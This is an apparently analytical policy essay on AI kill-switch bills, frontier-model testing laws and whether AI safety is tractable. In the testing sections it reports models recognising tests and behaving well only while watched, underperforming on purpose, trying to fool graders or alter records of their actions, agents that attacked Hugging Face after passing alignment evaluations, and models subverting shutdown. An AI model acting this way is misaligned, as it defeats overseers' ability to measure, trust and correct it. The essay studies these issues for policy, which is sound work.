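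On the legal site Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill gives the power to the secretary of homeland security but is vague about what could be shut off. A "covered technology" might be one version of a model or everything built on it, though a proportionate order could be limited to a single account. The bill lists the incidents that would justify a shutdown but sets no standard of proof for deciding that one has occurred.

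Those answers are still better than the rules that applied in June. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises another Lawfare article, in which Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Lieu's bill would require consultation, a report to Congress and a route to court. Someone who fears that officials will abuse a shutdown power could support the bill as a limit on them, but only if it replaced the use of export law, which the bill does not provide for.

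Another objection is that the switch itself could do damage. For example, an attacker could gain control of it, or a mistaken order could stop a model that air traffic or hospitals have come to depend on. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) states the strongest form of this objection in its title. The bill directs DHS to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on what companies must be able to do. It doesn't require the same consideration before an emergency order, apart from a general proportionality requirement.

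Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would leave the decision with the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he worried about systems that improve themselves until people can no longer control them. A company usually knows more about its model than DHS does and can act faster. But it loses money when it stops a product or a test, and OpenAI's staff decided in June to let theirs continue.

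On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can stop. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes Paul as saying the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry from the floor in one day.

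Paul's example is a fair objection to a broad mandate, but it has less force against Lieu's bill, whose revenue and training thresholds would exempt most medical software. The example doesn't show that Paul has a different idea of what AI can do. A senator who took the danger seriously could still object to passing such a law without a hearing.

Neither bill has become law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators of both parties were already saying before Kennedy's attempt that no AI bill would advance. Lieu's bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. He wanted Congress to pass it before new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills expire. By then Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls.

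At an event on 1 December, Lieu said he prefers laws that set broad standards and leave the details to agencies, because technical requirements go out of date (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). His kill switch bill follows this approach only in part. DHS could revise every year which companies and systems the bill covers, but it could not revise the definitions of a covered incident and a loss-of-control scenario. If the testing exemption turns out to cover the next escape, Congress will have to amend the exemption itself.

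## Whether tests can show that a model is safe

A shutdown power helps only after someone notices a problem. Many policymakers would rather catch a dangerous model before its release, and they expect tests to do this. Yet the main American laws and bills on frontier models mostly require companies to disclose their test results, and they do not require a model to pass.

### The argument from testing

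Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for testing in a June 2026 essay. He compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Under his proposal, models would go through technical tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that failed. According to Ojha's summary in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, Amodei reasons that some risks are now specific enough to test, and that governments can regulate what they can test.

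The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests can detect the properties that make a model dangerous.
2. A model's behaviour in tests before release predicts its behaviour afterwards.
3. A competent body can run the tests.
4. Test results should therefore decide whether a company may release a model.

The conclusion also depends on whether it seems worse to hold back a safe model or to release a dangerous one, and two people who trust the tests equally can disagree about that.

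### Disclosing a result and passing a test

Under a disclosure law, a company may comply fully even if it publishes an alarming test result and releases the model anyway. The law relies on customers, journalists, investors and courts to react. If a law instead requires a model to pass a test, whoever sets the pass mark decides whether the model can be released.

The Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in draft in June 2026, is mainly a disclosure law with audits. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess it. They would also have to publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments, "before, or concurrently with" its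 release.

The sponsors turned the frontier-model part of the draft into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced in July, and kept the same timing for reports. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an assessment from a licensed verifier at least every six months. The verifier would have to report sooner if it found that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

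The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Otherwise, the model could go on sale without prior approval, unlike an airliner, which cannot enter service until a regulator approves its design.

The bill's safety standard is also hard to test. It treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A tester can report that a model completed most of a simulated cyberattack. But to estimate the probability of a disaster from that result, the tester has to guess who would attempt a real attack, what else they would need and how well their targets would defend themselves. Because these guesses can differ, two competent verifiers could reach opposite verdicts from the same results.

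Obernolte nevertheless said that the bill "will protect Americans from catastrophic risk", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Sponsors usually make such claims about their bills, so the remark is weak evidence of what he thinks verifiers can do.

The bill's prospects are poor. In September it was still listed in a House committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and like Lieu's kill switch bill, it will expire on 3 January unless Congress passes it by then. None of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election.

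President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for government tests, but companies can decline them. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, describes a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to selected partners. The order expressly states that it cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests companies may feel obliged to take part anyway, because refusing could damage their reputations and attract national security scrutiny.

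Doubts about testing do not seem to explain why the order is so mild. Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands-on AI oversight* (2026) reports that an earlier draft called for up to 90 days, and that Trump withdrew it over concerns that it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. Someone could think three months is too long to wait for tests while still believing that the tests work.

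In August the White House gave a few companies an outline of its testing framework. The following month, LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the White House had not published the details. More than two dozen advocates had asked for them, and one group had sued. Secrecy has an advantage, because companies can't train their models on questions they have never seen. But it prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests are any good.

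### Anthropic's draft and the state laws

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill does not require a model to pass a test, though Amodei's essay might lead one to expect that it would. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Department of Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

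Outside evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, but their report alone would not block a model. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a court would make that decision "without deference" to the evaluators or the Commerce Department. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

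Hashim attributes these hurdles to how the government treated Anthropic, which it had forced to withdraw two models in June. If he is right, the draft reflects distrust of officials more than of tests. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and remains unconvinced. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

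California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also rely on disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that the two states already require developers to publish a safety framework and the results of their evaluations. Anthropic supported SB 53 when it was still a bill, partly because it would turn existing practice at several companies into law.

California has since gone further. LaCasse reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which has a state agency designate organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Their deadlines are January 2028 and January 2029, a long wait at the present pace of AI development. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic disagrees with other large companies about the proposal, according to The Information's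 *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to making release depend on an assessment. Companies that sign it promise to assess a model's most serious risks and to go ahead only if they judge those risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria and makes the first judgement, so the process still differs considerably from an examination by a regulator.

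| Measure | Status | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | The company |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, in committee in September 2026 | The company, unless the secretary of commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Executive order on voluntary reviews | Signed in June 2026; details unpublished in September | The company |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic is revising it | The company, unless a court blocks the model |
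| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | The company |
| EU code of practice | In use since 2025; the Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 | The company, by its own criteria, unless the Commission intervenes |

### What a test can detect

A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network without help, it can hack. If it fails, it may be unable to hack, or it may have refused, lacked a useful tool, run out of time or received poor instructions. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance, and a negative result is weak evidence if the elicitation was poor. After release, thousands of users will keep trying to draw out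 the capability, some more patiently than the testers did.

A model may also perform below its ability with no indication that it is doing so. A tester who saw only the weaker results would underestimate the model, and this error would matter most for dangerous skills. Testers could check for underperformance by giving the model matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose and comparing the scores.

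Tendencies raise a different problem, because tests measure how often a model does something and rarely show that it never will. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 of a set of independent trials, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and this is often its weakest assumption.

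Failure rates help people choose between models, but they don't determine what rate a legislator should allow. A rate that people would tolerate in a chatbot that suggests recipes could be far too high for an agent that moves money.

Testers can measure little about some harms before a model is released. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison, finds that American bills focus on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and, in most cases, loss of control. European rules add societal risks such as large-scale manipulation. A laboratory test can show whether a model writes persuasive messages, but their effect on a country also depends on who sends them, how they spread and what people already believe.

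Researchers treat much of this work as unfinished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists evaluations of AI systems and assessment of loss-of-control risk among the subjects that need more research.

### Whether good behaviour lasts after release

On 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, directly challenged the idea that tests predict a model's later behaviour. He told a Senate subcommittee that people's ability to notice misalignment is about to fall sharply, for three reasons (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

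Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a model that does so can behave well until the test ends. Kokotajlo therefore expects that evaluations "will soon provide almost no evidence" about behaviour in new situations. For several years, developers have also been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but he thinks this period is ending. Models are also becoming extremely good at hacking, and some have already tried to fool grading systems or alter the records of what they did, so a misaligned model might be able to hide the evidence.

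He cited the recent example of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They had apparently received some alignment training and had "reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations". The word "apparently" is his, so the detail may be second-hand. If it is correct, the agents seriously misbehaved after getting acceptable test results, though a single case doesn't show how often that happens.

"Almost no evidence" probably goes too far. A model that spots some tests will miss others, particularly if testers copy real work closely. Bad results would also still be informative, since a model that misbehaves even when it suspects a test is a cause for concern. Kokotajlo is also an advocate who wants the government to slow the automation of AI research. But his argument requires only that a model might recognise a test and have a reason to behave differently, and a regulator who sees a perfect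 score can't easily rule that out.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with the AI Futures Project about most things, also doubt that testing a model on its own reveals much. They think harm depends largely on how people use the model and the setting in which they use it. A model that was harmless as a chatbot may become dangerous when its developer connects it to a bank's payment system. The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for this by requiring a new report after a substantial change, such as adding a feature or publishing the model's weights.

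Release may also be the wrong time to test. Kokotajlo worries most about models that companies use internally to build their successors, and a test before release would come too late for those. The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use, and would require large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from that use about every three months. Hashim dislikes most of Anthropic's draft but thinks it has better provisions on failed containment and automated AI research.

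### Who would run the tests

AI evaluators have not had the decades that aviation regulators have had to build up staff, methods and records of accidents. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal by OpenAI for governing frontier AI and found far more detail in it on how federal law would override state law than on how anyone would measure risk. Most of what the scheme needed, including the institutions to carry out assessments, did not exist yet.

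The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the executive order to build on the work of CAISI, the government's testing centre, which already had voluntary agreements to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its budget. The money would help CAISI hire, but CAISI would have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

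The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have recognised that there may be no competent body to do the assessments. The largest developers would not need an assessment until a year after the government licensed the first verifier with capacity to take a client. Congress's auditors would also report each year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were. But if no suitable organisation applied for a licence, the requirement would never take effect.

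Private verifiers also depend on the companies they judge. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who predicts they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, thinks the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because verifiers could compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose approved models later proved unsafe.

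That threat might keep verifiers honest, but the bill weakens it by protecting them from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe happens. Verifiers would also have few customers, so losing one could ruin a small firm. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, who feared that the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk.

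### What outside evaluators can see

An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model learns much less than one who can read its full reasoning, test it without safeguards and ask staff what went wrong during training. Kokotajlo criticized how little access the non-profit evaluator METR had at OpenAI after the July attack. He said it could investigate only one of several incidents and had six days on the premises.

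Company reports can't fill the gap. Dario Amodei admits that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists this among the principles for AI legislation that Amodei proposed in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily towards those principles.

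Evaluators inside a company can find things that no test of a model would reveal. For example, an outsider who had seen OpenAI's alarm in June might have questioned the decision to let the evaluation continue.

A company that grants access voluntarily, though, could withdraw it under commercial pressure. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a legal right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would require them to report any important limit on what they saw. Readers could then tell how thorough the search was when a verifier found no problems.

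### What imperfect tests are good for

Tests work best for misuse. A fraudster or terrorist wants the model's help, so testers can play that role and measure how much the model helps. Finding that it does help is useful even if the tests miss other dangers, because the developer can add safeguards, restrict access or warn likely targets. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan decided to support federal legislation after the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cybersecurity. She was persuaded by a measured capability, although that measurement couldn't show what the next model would do.

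Some lawmakers already focus on such dangers. Semafor quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the bill he was negotiating would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". That is a reasonable place to start, but a law limited to those threats would not cover the danger that alarms Kokotajlo most.

Tests also leave a record. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would publish its risk assessments and face penalties for knowingly misleading statements about them. The largest developers and their verifiers would keep unredacted assessments for at least five years. If a model later caused harm, investigators could compare what the company predicted with what happened. Over time, researchers would also learn from these comparisons which tests predict real behaviour.

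Lawmakers could therefore treat the two results differently. A law could forbid the release of a model that shows a specified dangerous capability until its developer adds effective safeguards, without treating every other model as safe. Such a rule would rely on tests only to detect danger, which they can often do. But it would give companies a reason not to search very hard, since a capability that nobody finds can't delay a release. The rule would work much better if someone other than the developer chose the tests and had enough access to the model to run them properly.

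## Whether the safety problem can be solved, and what policy follows

A test can reveal that a model is dangerous without showing how to make it safe. Whether a legislature should then require a fix, fund research or ban the model depends partly on the problem's tractability, meaning how far people can solve it with known or foreseeable methods in the time available.

### Three questions about tractability

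Whether the safety problem can be solved involves three questions: whether a method exists, whether it will still work on more capable systems, and whether it will be ready before companies build those systems.

The answers can differ even for a single problem, such as training a model to be honest. Developers can already use human raters to reward true answers and penalise false ones, but this method may fail when a model writes a proof or a program that no rater can check. Debate between AI systems might help. Nobody knows whether it will be reliable soon enough, and companies are continuing to develop AI in the meantime.

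A minister who calls safety achievable and a researcher who calls it unsolved may both be right if the minister means that engineers can contain today's models and the researcher is thinking of much more capable ones.

Forecasts differ on how much time there is to solve the safety problem. Kokotajlo told the Senate subcommittee that he would guess about a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, which some observers take as a sign that full automation is coming. In a House of Lords debate in January, one peer feared "a window of only, say, five years" for protecting humanity from superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI by 2050. These forecasts concern different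 events, but they all bear on whether a safety method that needs ten years of work would be ready in time.

Policymakers' proposals rest on roughly four beliefs, and one lawmaker can hold several of them about different dangers.

| Belief | Policy it supports | Evidence that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods exist, but companies don't always use them | Require their use | A serious failure at a company that had applied the required methods properly |
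| Methods are missing but within reach | Fund research or slow development | Years of well-funded work with little progress, or a reliable method found early |
| Methods will not arrive in time | Prohibit the most dangerous systems | A method that keeps working as models become more capable, or signs that progress in AI is stalling |
| The danger is overstated | Rely on existing law | Serious harm that existing regulators had no power to prevent |

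### Requiring the methods that exist

In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reviewed the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute. He concluded that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

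If that is right, the sensible remedy is to make companies do what they already know how to do. Narayan promised only to consider whether to strengthen protections through official security guidance and a forthcoming statutory code. Some American bills are stricter. One Senate bill would require tests of advanced models and impose a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

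Many researchers accept the minister's premise for today's systems. The *Singapore Consensus* noted that people had known for years how to mitigate some of the recent incidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary engineering controls to address much of the risk. But one of the incidents happened at the AI Security Institute, which employs specialists in this subject. If they can fail to apply a known method, a legal duty to apply it will not guarantee that companies do.

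The minister's premise is also narrow, because keeping a model inside a test environment is a different problem from giving it the right goals. In its comments on the Hugging Face attack, CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, wrote that reliably aligning frontier models "remains an unsolved scientific challenge". Both claims can be true, because developers may be able to contain a model they can't align. Narayan also didn't claim that today's controls would hold stronger systems. He warned that capabilities advancing faster than the techniques for controlling them could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security.

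### Funding research or slowing down

Lawmakers who think safety methods are missing often propose funding research to develop them. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Brad Sherman's office, says that society spends trillions of dollars on making AI more powerful while "virtually no research is being done" on preventing it from becoming self-aware, with ambitions of its own. This is an exaggeration, because companies, universities and the British institute all study how to prevent unintended goals. It also links the danger to self-awareness, which a system doesn't need to pursue a goal that nobody gave it. But someone who corrected both mistakes could still support Sherman's proposal, since it depends mainly on the belief that more research would help.

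To find out how much time is left, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would first have NIST, the federal standards agency, track how well AI systems can improve themselves. Pat Harrigan, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, says in an announcement from the Office of Rep. Whitesides that people need to understand this "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it". The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

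Other bills would slow development directly. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the pause on advanced AI would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. In March, Sanders had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

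Both of these pauses would end when officials or legislators had written rules, whether or not researchers had solved alignment. A department could finish its rules in eighteen months. It could then refuse to approve any system that lacked a reliable safeguard, but the temporary pause might last for decades. The sponsors don't resolve this in their summary. The choice matters because people who want time for research and people who want time for regulation would end the pause on different dates.

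A pause also helps only if researchers can make progress during it. Many probably could, since they have a long list of unfinished work and better models to study than they had a few years ago. But some problems may appear only in systems more capable than today's, and a pause would delay research on those problems.

Two American think tanks share much of this analysis but want different things. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a progressive organisation, calls the potential threat from automated AI research significant and "time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively", and it wants a special committee of both houses. John Kennedy had rejected Rand Paul's idea of a study committee because he thought it would cause delay, but the Center regards a committee as the best hope of getting something done, presumably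 because no existing committee has produced a law.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, is more cautious about the evidence. Its paper *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but says that automation's effect on capabilities and its risks are less well understood. It still recommends some preparation, partly because the direct risks could be serious and partly because a political backlash could produce badly reasoned laws if AI causes disruption and the government is unprepared. The institute's example of such a law is a broad ban on new data centres, which Sanders has proposed.

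Neither the Center for American Progress nor the Institute for Progress argues that AI safety is impossible or that companies have it under control. Both worry about Congress acting too late, but the Institute for Progress also worries about Congress acting badly.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

On 8 September, two weeks before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK Parliament. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes him as telling MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control".

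Most safety researchers would agree with that sentence, but it describes only what people know today, and by itself it supports funding research as much as it supports a ban. To justify a ban, one must also believe that nobody will find a method before somebody builds the system. A permanent ban requires believing either that nobody will ever find one or that superintelligence would be unacceptable even under control.

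The British bill seems to depend on the last of these beliefs, which is about power rather than tractability. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign group's own draft, defines a system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The bill would ban even a perfectly obedient system with this ability. Someone who fears that a company's owner could use such a system to take over the country would want this ban however well alignment research was going.

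The draft also leaves little room for a company to argue that it has made its system safe. Following a voluntary safety code is no defence to a charge of intentionally developing superintelligence. When a court decides whether a developer was reckless, extra precautions to manage a superintelligence rather than prevent one don't count in the developer's favour. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could pay up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

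Yet the ban relies on safety methods of its own. No one can test directly whether a model could overthrow a government, so the draft also restricts "precursor" skills, including hacking, manipulating people and acquiring money. The home secretary would have to require developers to filter training data and to avoid rewarding these skills. Every six months, ministers would have to review their published evidence that the precautions were adequate. These rules can work only if engineers can make a model better at useful work without making it better at dangerous work. For hacking, that may be very hard, because the knowledge needed to repair software can also be used to break it. The draft acknowledges that skills can transfer in this way and would require the home secretary to regulate it, but regulation can't separate the skills if engineers don't know how to.

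The draft would also criminalise automated AI research, with the same maximum penalty, if an AI system did much of the work without a person approving each important stage in advance. The definition includes testing and validating AI systems, so a laboratory might break the law if it had an AI system search other models for dangerous behaviour and design its own experiments. This could matter a great deal if only AI systems can do research fast enough to keep up with other AI systems.

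The American bill may instead prohibit too much. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, applies the ban to any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That threshold is much lower than the one in the researchers' definition, and today's best models already match most people on many kinds of written work. Unless the bill's full text compares systems with leading experts, a court could find that the country's most popular chatbots are superintelligent. Casar probably does not want this, since he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

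Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people. Models have already deceived people in tests. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands. The bill would ban superintelligence because nobody can control it, yet it assumes that developers can reliably remove some of the behaviour that makes it hard to control, when so far they can only make that behaviour rarer.

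A national ban also can't control what other countries build. The British draft exempts work done wholly abroad, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the proposal as a first step towards an international agreement. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear talks with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Inspectors could count missiles, and they might be able to count AI chips, which the British draft would monitor through a register of suppliers. They would find it harder to notice a new training method that needed fewer chips.

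Among researchers, Roman Yampolskiy accepts the strongest premise, that permanent control is impossible. Others support a ban without making that claim. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present path, but he called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future" rather than permanently.

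### Relying on existing law

People who believe the danger is overstated have less reason to worry about whether the safety problem can be solved, since a small or distant problem doesn't need a quick solution. Legislators who believe this have many researchers on their side. In Field's survey, 43% of researchers agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. But politicians who oppose new AI laws often give other reasons.

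President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. That is an argument about competition with China, and someone could make it while believing the technology is extremely dangerous. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, prefers a "partnership" with AI companies. This suggests he trusts the companies to deal with the risks, which is different from thinking the risks are small.

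Enthusiasm is even harder to interpret. According to the article published by the Office of Rep. Min, Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, opened the April roundtable by calling one company's automated factories the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen. He later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Many of the others said they were worried about Anthropic's Mythos model. Burlison may have been worried too, since a person can want a factory in his district and also want limits on what its supplier sells.

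The House AI task force's report of December 2024 makes a more considered case for caution. Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* lists the report's principles, which include asking whether an AI problem is really new, leaving regulation to the agencies responsible for each sector, and taking an incremental approach. On this view, a hospital regulator should handle medical AI because it understands hospitals. Incremental lawmaking also suits legislators who are unsure, because a small law is easier to correct than a large one.

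The Center for AI Policy's *How Congress Dropped the Ball on AI Safety* objected that the report used the word "catastrophic" only once in 273 pages, in a footnote. The members may have thought catastrophe too uncertain to legislate on, or they may not have agreed about it, so the word count doesn't show that they considered and rejected it. An incremental approach assumes that the first failures will be small enough to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is likely, but many safety researchers don't.

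The British government also relies on existing law, though it doesn't call the danger overstated. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer of 28 September, says that advanced AI brings "serious risks" and that existing regulators control most AI systems "at the point of use". But by Narayan's own account, all of the summer's incidents arose in testing or development, before any hospital or bank had bought the systems, so a regulator of hospitals or banks would have had no reason to be involved.

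Ministers seem to have noticed this. In a 23 September letter to a parliamentary committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was examining how its institutions need to respond and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support Sobel's bill but was open to narrower measures on national security.

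The same government had also told the Lords in January that people still debate the definition of superintelligence and "whether it is achievable" (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In March, Narayan said in answer to another question that many experts take loss of control seriously and that the AI Security Institute was researching it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Within nine months, one government had called superintelligence possibly unachievable, funded research on controlling advanced AI, said that existing methods would have stopped the latest incidents, and left most regulation to existing bodies. These positions are compatible, but quoting only one would misrepresent how tractable the government considers the problem.

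### "It can't be made safe" and "the companies will fix it"

Both of these slogans turn a question with several parts into a yes or no. "It can't be made safe" doesn't specify which system, what danger or how much risk is acceptable. Developers can already make a hosted chatbot much less likely to explain how to build a bomb, but they can't yet guarantee that a system more capable than its supervisors will keep following their instructions. Whether someone finds the slogan absurd or obvious may depend on which of these systems they have in mind.

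The slogan also blurs the difference between an unsolved problem and an impossible one. Nobody knew how to build an airplane in 1850, and nobody knows how to build a perpetual motion machine now, but only the perpetual motion machine is impossible. Most safety researchers treat alignment as unsolved but possibly solvable, since they would otherwise have little reason to work on it.

Sen. Bernie Sanders sometimes claims more than his evidence supports. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that the heads of AI companies publicly acknowledge that the technology "is escaping their control". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their models hacked real systems, but OpenAI then found its agents and stopped them. The OpenAI incident shows that the company's controls were alarmingly poor, but not that control is impossible.

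The view that "the companies will fix it" has the opposite fault. People who hold it take a company's skill at making models capable as evidence that it can make them safe, and assume that it will spend enough time and money on doing so. The companies themselves have been less confident that their safeguards will work. The same press release quotes promises from Meta and OpenAI to stop development if they couldn't keep it safe, and a similar promise that Anthropic made in 2023.

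*Pacing the Frontier* fits neither slogan well. Chief executives and chief scientists who ask a government to help develop the tools for slowing down evidently don't expect their companies to manage alone. But they also continue to build frontier models, so most of them presumably don't think safety is impossible. Their jobs may make them too optimistic, just as campaigners' jobs may make campaigners too pessimistic.

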